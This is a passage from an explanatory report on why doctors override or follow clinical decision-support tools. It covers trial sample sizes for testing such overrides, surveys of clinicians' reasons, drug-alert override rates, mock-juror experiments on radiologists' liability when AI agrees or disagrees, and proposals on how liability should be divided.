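| Polyp trial | No count of overrides | Net effect on accuracy only |
| Ankle trial | Departures from the rules in either direction | Not reported |
| SHAKED | How often doctors used the tool | Not reported |

Even a complete record would not show whether overriding helped. Doctors tend to override the advice when patients look ill, and those patients are more likely to have a heart attack whether or not they are tested, so overriding could appear dangerous even if it saved lives. If doctors instead tested mainly anxious but healthy patients, overriding could appear safer than it was.

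Randomisation would solve this problem, but missed disease is so rare that the trial would have to be very large. Suppose researchers want to know whether a policy of testing less raises the share of missed cases from 0.5% to 1%. If they accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting a real increase, the number of patients needed in each group is approximately

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

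With p₁ = 0.005 and p₂ = 0.01, n is about 4,670, so the trial needs roughly 9,300 patients. All of them must be patients for whom the tool advised against testing, because data from other patients would not show whether that advice was safe.

That is the most favourable case. The number grows quickly under more realistic conditions:

| Situation | Rates compared | Cleared patients needed |
|---|---|---|
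| Every doctor follows the assigned policy | 0.5% and 1% | 9,300 |
| Another 0.5% of patients in each group die of unrelated causes, and the trial counts all deaths | 1% and 1.5% | 15,500 |
| The new policy changes care for only half of the patients it should affect | 0.5% and 0.75% | 31,200 |
| Doctors may override in one group but not in the other, and they test a random 10% of cleared patients | 0.9% and 1% | 295,000 |

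Poor adherence is both a practical and a statistical problem. The University of Basel (2026) reports that in PRESC1SE-MI, only about a third of the one-hour blood samples were taken within the recommended time. A trial like this can show that introducing a policy was safe, but it may provide little evidence about what would happen if everyone followed it.

The last row of the table assumes that doctors choose patients no better than chance. If testing the 10% of cleared patients they chose found half of the missed cases, the rates would again be 0.5% and 1%, and 9,300 patients would be enough. The trial is therefore most feasible if doctors are very good at choosing when to override, but the trial would be needed to measure how good they are.

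Randomising whole hospitals, as HiSTORIC and RAPIDx AI did, further raises the number of patients needed because patients at the same hospital tend to have similar outcomes. With 800 cleared patients per hospital and a correlation of only 0.001 between their outcomes, researchers must multiply the sample by 1 + 799 × 0.001, or about 1.8. The trial would then need nearly 17,000 patients instead of 9,300, across 21 hospitals. In the polyp trial, 337 polyps were enough because about one diagnosis in four was wrong and laboratory analysis revealed every mistake.

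A more direct trial would wait until a doctor had decided to override and recorded the reason, then randomise the patient to the test or to careful follow-up without it. These patients would probably be at higher risk than most, so the trial could be smaller. If missed cases caused serious harm in 4% of patients without the test and 2% with it, about 2,300 overrides would be enough. Researchers would still have to screen about 45,000 cleared patients to find them, assuming the 5% rate of probable overrides among discharged patients in ESC-TROP.

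Doctors would also have to accept that random assignment might rule out a test they wanted. Few would agree to this for a man who was grey and sweating. They might agree for a patient whose only worrying finding was a troponin slightly below the cutoff, if they were unsure whether to test him.

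## Surveys and mock juries: why clinicians override or comply

A doctor may order a test against a tool's advice because she has seen something the tool missed, because the patient wants the test, or because she fears being sued if she misses a disease. Order logs and trials usually record the test but not the reason. Researchers therefore survey doctors about their reasons, and run experiments with mock jurors to help show whether the fear of lawsuits is justified.

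### Reasons for testing anyway

Soterios Gyftopoulos and colleagues at New York University looked for reasons in the records of 208 emergency patients who had a lung scan in early 2016. AuntMinnie reports that 46 of the scans were unwarranted under all three scoring methods they applied. About 43% of the scans the rules marked as avoidable were in patients with at least one risk factor the rules do not include, such as pregnancy or chronic kidney disease.

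A risk factor missing from the rule is a good reason to override it if the factor raises the probability of a clot enough. But fewer than half of the avoidable scans (43%) were in patients with such a factor, and even in those patients the factor may not have prompted the scan, because some patients whose scans fitted the rules probably had one too.

Gyftopoulos and colleagues think that many of the doctors trusted their own overall impression more than a rule. They did not ask the doctors, but inferred this partly from earlier studies. Such trust can be reasonable, since French and Belgian emergency doctors separated patients by risk better than the Wells score did. The researchers suggest a tool that shows the doctor the calculated risk and asks whether she agrees before it recommends anything. Her answer would also show whether she overrode the advice because she thought the risk was higher.

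*Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* reports a 2026 survey of 65 radiologists about software that flags bleeding inside the skull. Half trusted the software when it agreed with their own reading, but only two (3.1%) trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression. False alarms may be part of the reason, since only 18.5% thought they were rare enough to be acceptable. But doctors may follow a tool more than they realise. In Bernstein and colleagues' experiment with chest X-rays, false AI labels changed many of the radiologists' decisions.

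Doctors also order tests they do not believe the patient needs. Markus and colleagues cite a survey in which over 85% of emergency physicians said their own department ordered too many tests, and 97% said at least some of the advanced scans they personally ordered were medically unnecessary. Disagreement with guidelines therefore cannot fully explain needless testing.

Fear of missing something plausibly helps explain why clinicians override advice against further testing. *Radiologist burnout* cites a survey of breast-imaging specialists in which fear of a lawsuit was the third most common source of stress, affecting over 52%. The survey measured stress, so it does not show how many extra tests that fear produces.

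A patient's wishes can also justify overriding the advice. *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (UVA Research News, 2026) summarises a commentary by the physicians Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman. They argue that choosing tests and treatments means choosing which risks a particular patient should accept, and that patients' goals often differ from those that trials measure. A man who lives two hours from a hospital might reasonably want a second troponin test before he goes home, even if his risk is slightly below the usual threshold. Wanting a CT scan only because a friend had one doesn't change the scan's medical benefits and harms.

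Some causes of overriding probably never appear in a survey or a typed explanation. For example, emergency doctors admit more patients when their mental load is heavy, but few would give that as their reason.

### Alert fatigue

Doctors can learn to ignore software that interrupts them too often. This is called alert fatigue, and it may lead them to dismiss an important warning along with the trivial ones.

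Most research on clinicians overriding decision support concerns prescriptions. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies of drug alerts. Doctors overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of the alerts, depending on the study. In many of the studies, pharmacists or physicians checked the overrides against guidelines and the patients' charts. They judged between 29.4% and 100% of the overrides appropriate.

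| Type of alert | Alerts that doctors overrode | Overrides that reviewers judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–95% | 63.4–100% |
| Interaction between drugs | 56.3–95.6% | 0–95% |
| Dose | 82–96.8% | 43.9–88.8% |
| Risk in older patients | 2.1–87.1% | 14.3–57% |
| Kidney function | 74.4–97.1% | 27–87.5% |

A high override rate therefore does not by itself show that doctors are careless. If reviewers agree with nearly every override of an allergy alert, the alert is probably at fault, and Poly and colleagues suggest revising such alerts first. But all five studies that examined harm from drugs, out of 23, found more of it after inappropriate overrides.

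The share of overrides judged appropriate varies so widely between studies that an average would mean little. Reviewers in one intensive-care study judged none of the drug-interaction alert overrides appropriate, while those in another approved 84%. The hospitals had different alerts and patients, and each research team wrote its own criteria.

The doctors' most common explanations were that they would monitor the patient and that the patient had tolerated the drug before. A reviewer can look up whether a patient has taken a drug safely, but would find it harder to check an explanation such as "looks unwell", which a doctor might give for ordering a scan.

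Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System*, studied 102,887 drug alerts in the emergency department of a large South Korean hospital. The alerts appeared as a line of text in the order form, so doctors could carry on without closing a window. Doctors overrode 63.8% of the alerts overall, 57.1% for the most severely ill patients and 68.6% for the least severely ill, which suggests that they took more care with sicker patients.

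Residents, who are doctors still in training, overrode 64.2% of their alerts, compared with 55.9% for senior faculty. In experiments with AI diagnoses, by contrast, less experienced doctors tended to follow the tool more closely. The residents may have overridden a larger share partly because they received more alerts, about 260 each over 18 months, compared with about 17 for each faculty member. Yoo and colleagues did not assess whether the overrides were appropriate, so the residents may have been right to override more alerts.

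Alerts advising against scans are much less frequent than drug alerts. The Korean department's software produced about 187 drug alerts a day. In the Boston emergency department that Yan and colleagues studied, doctors ordered about three lung scans a day, and only some of those orders triggered an alert. Scan alerts alone are unlikely to cause alert fatigue, although a doctor who has dismissed dozens of drug alerts during a shift may dismiss a scan alert out of habit.

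The percentages for drug alerts are also of little use for judging whether it is appropriate to override advice against a test. Reviewers judge a drug override by whether the prescription was safe, but to judge a scan ordered against advice, they would need to know whether the patient's probability of disease was above the testing threshold.

### What mock jurors decided

Michael Bernstein of Brown University, who led the chest X-ray experiment, has also studied AI's effect on how jurors judge radiologists. The results appeared in *NEJM AI* in June 2025. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), more than 1,300 members of the public read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a chest abnormality, and decided whether the radiologist was liable.

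The researchers randomly assigned participants to five versions of the story. One version did not mention AI. In the others, the AI had either found the abnormality or missed it too, and some participants also learned how often the AI made mistakes. The table shows the share who sided with the patient in four of the versions.

| What participants learned | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
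| No mention of AI | 56.3% | 63.5% |
| The AI also missed it | 50.0% | 65.2% |
| The AI also missed it, and they learned its error rate | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI had flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |

Mock jurors sided with the patient most often when the AI had found what the radiologist missed. The share who did so was 17 percentage points higher in the brain-bleed case, and 15 points higher in the lung-cancer case, than when nobody mentioned AI.

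An AI that made the same mistake gave the radiologist little protection. 2 Minute Medicine's *juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that neither difference from the version without AI was statistically significant, but the study was too small to rule out some protection. In the brain-bleed case, the result is compatible with a range from about 19 percentage points fewer verdicts for the patient to 6 points more.

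The error rate in the third row is the *false omission rate*, the share of the AI's "normal" results that are wrong (one minus the negative predictive value). When participants knew this rate, about a third sided with the patient in the brain-bleed case, a much smaller share than when the story did not mention AI. The effect in the lung-cancer case was smaller and could be due to chance.

Bernstein's explanation is that people tend to think AI is always right until they hear about its mistakes. This fits the cases in which the AI and the radiologist disagreed, where information about errors also made participants more sympathetic to the radiologist. It fits the third row less well. If participants had thought the AI was infallible, its agreement should have helped the radiologist a great deal, and hearing about its mistakes should have reduced that help. Perhaps participants instead concluded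 from the error rate that even a good reader will sometimes miss a bleed.

The participants had fewer details than a real jury would, and in a trial both sides could also call experts to argue about the scan and the software. So the experiment is better evidence that AI can influence jurors than it is of how often radiologists would lose in court.

### Does rejecting AI advice look unreasonable?

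In a second line of research, participants judged doctors who accepted or rejected an AI system's advice about treatment. This research began with *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, an experiment that Kevin Tobia and colleagues ran with 2,000 Americans in March 2020. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026), Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment in the United States and extended it to Germany, where judges rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts.

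Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose doctor consulted the hospital's AI system about her chemotherapy. The system recommended either the standard dose or a non-standard one, and the doctor accepted or rejected the recommendation. The treatment harmed the woman in every version. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

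| AI's advice and the doctor's decision | US public | German public | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Non-standard dose, accepted | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Non-standard dose, rejected | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

All three groups thought it more reasonable to accept standard advice than to reject it. A doctor who rejected standard advice departed from both the AI and ordinary practice, and received the lowest rating in each group, though the average was still above the midpoint of 4.

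Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that participants judged accepting and rejecting non-standard advice equally reasonable. Their test was generous, because it treated any difference smaller than half a standard deviation, or about 0.8 points for the US public, as equivalent. By that standard, the 0.7-point gap between accepting and rejecting standard advice would also count as equivalent. The researchers also excluded 43% of participants for not finishing the survey or failing attention checks.

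### The legal risks of following and overriding

Suppose the tool advises against further testing for the 58-year-old man with chest pain and a troponin of 31 ng/L, his doctor sends him home, and he has a heart attack and sues her. Her position would be closest to that of the radiologist who missed an abnormality that the AI also missed. She could tell the jury that her decision matched the tool's advice, but Bernstein's experiment gives no firm evidence that this would help. Evidence of the tool's low error rate might help her more.

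If a clinician overrides the advice and orders a CT scan that finds nothing, the patient has little to sue for. Tacconelli and colleagues explain that a malpractice claim in the United States or Germany requires an injury caused by the doctor's breach of duty of care. A severe reaction to the contrast dye might meet that requirement. A cancer caused by radiation would appear years later, and the patient could hardly prove which scan was responsible.

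Judging from the legal requirements, doctors are probably seldom sued over needless tests. Neither experiment included a doctor who had ordered one. If the scan did seriously injure the man, the chemotherapy results suggest that jurors might hold the override against the doctor, at least if the tool's advice matched standard care.

The experiment did include a case in which a radiologist dismissed an abnormality that the AI had flagged. This resembles the opposite override, in which a doctor decides against a test that the tool recommends. Together, the results imply that a doctor who mainly wants to avoid a lawsuit should order a test whenever she thinks one is needed or the tool recommends one. Under that policy, the tool could only add tests.

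Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* that Bernstein is concerned about "defensive medicine", in which doctors order extra scans and examinations to protect themselves. Defensive medicine would also affect how researchers should interpret override rates. A doctor who tests out of fear of a lawsuit may have no information beyond what the tool used, so her overrides would find disease no more often than tests on randomly chosen patients the tool had cleared.

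### Who should be liable

Doctors' freedom to override a tool can protect the company that made it. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes an Alabama wrongful-death case involving a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The developer was not liable because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. There are still few legal precedents on how AI changes malpractice liability.

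The public also consistently sees physicians as more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators, according to Johns Hopkins researchers quoted by Bettelheim. They argue that responsibility shifts unduly to doctors because people think doctors control how the technology is used. *Radiologist burnout* cites a European survey of radiologists in which 41% expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for harm involving AI, while another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

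The American Medical Association (AMA) wants to move some of this responsibility away from doctors. Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* that the AMA's October framework divides liability among physicians, developers and health systems. In November the association called for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. It also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. The AMA thinks a hospital, insurer or vendor that requires doctors to use a particular product should be responsible for harmful errors.

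The association argues that an AI system may give a plausible recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, and that the doctor may have no way to check what information it used. If a tool advised against further testing for the man with chest pain before his second troponin result arrived, his doctor might not know that the result was missing from the calculation.

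Parsons and Rodman made the contrasting case a month before the AMA's November call. They accept that departing from the technically correct answer is often good medicine, but write that "someone must answer for that deviation". In their view, a doctor who knows she will answer for the result weighs the options differently from a system that faces no consequences. This argument supports keeping doctors accountable for their decisions, but it does not require holding them liable for software errors they could not have detected.

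Hospitals generally agree with the AMA that developers and vendors should be responsible for monitoring how well their systems perform, because flaws in an opaque system are hard for a hospital to find. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, wants the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to keep its current approach to evaluating devices that use generative AI, and opposes monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. The FDA is considering whether AI-enabled devices need a new framework, but it oversees only software that meets the legal definition of a medical device.

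The wording of any new law would affect how often doctors override the tool. A law that protected doctors who followed bad advice, but not those who departed from good advice, would make following the tool legally safer. Doctors might then order fewer defensive tests, but they might also be less willing to test a patient who looked ill if the tool advised against it. A law that protected any reasonable decision, provided the reason was recorded at the time, would not favour following the tool. It would also encourage doctors to record why they overrode the advice, and researchers could compare those reasons with patients' outcomes.
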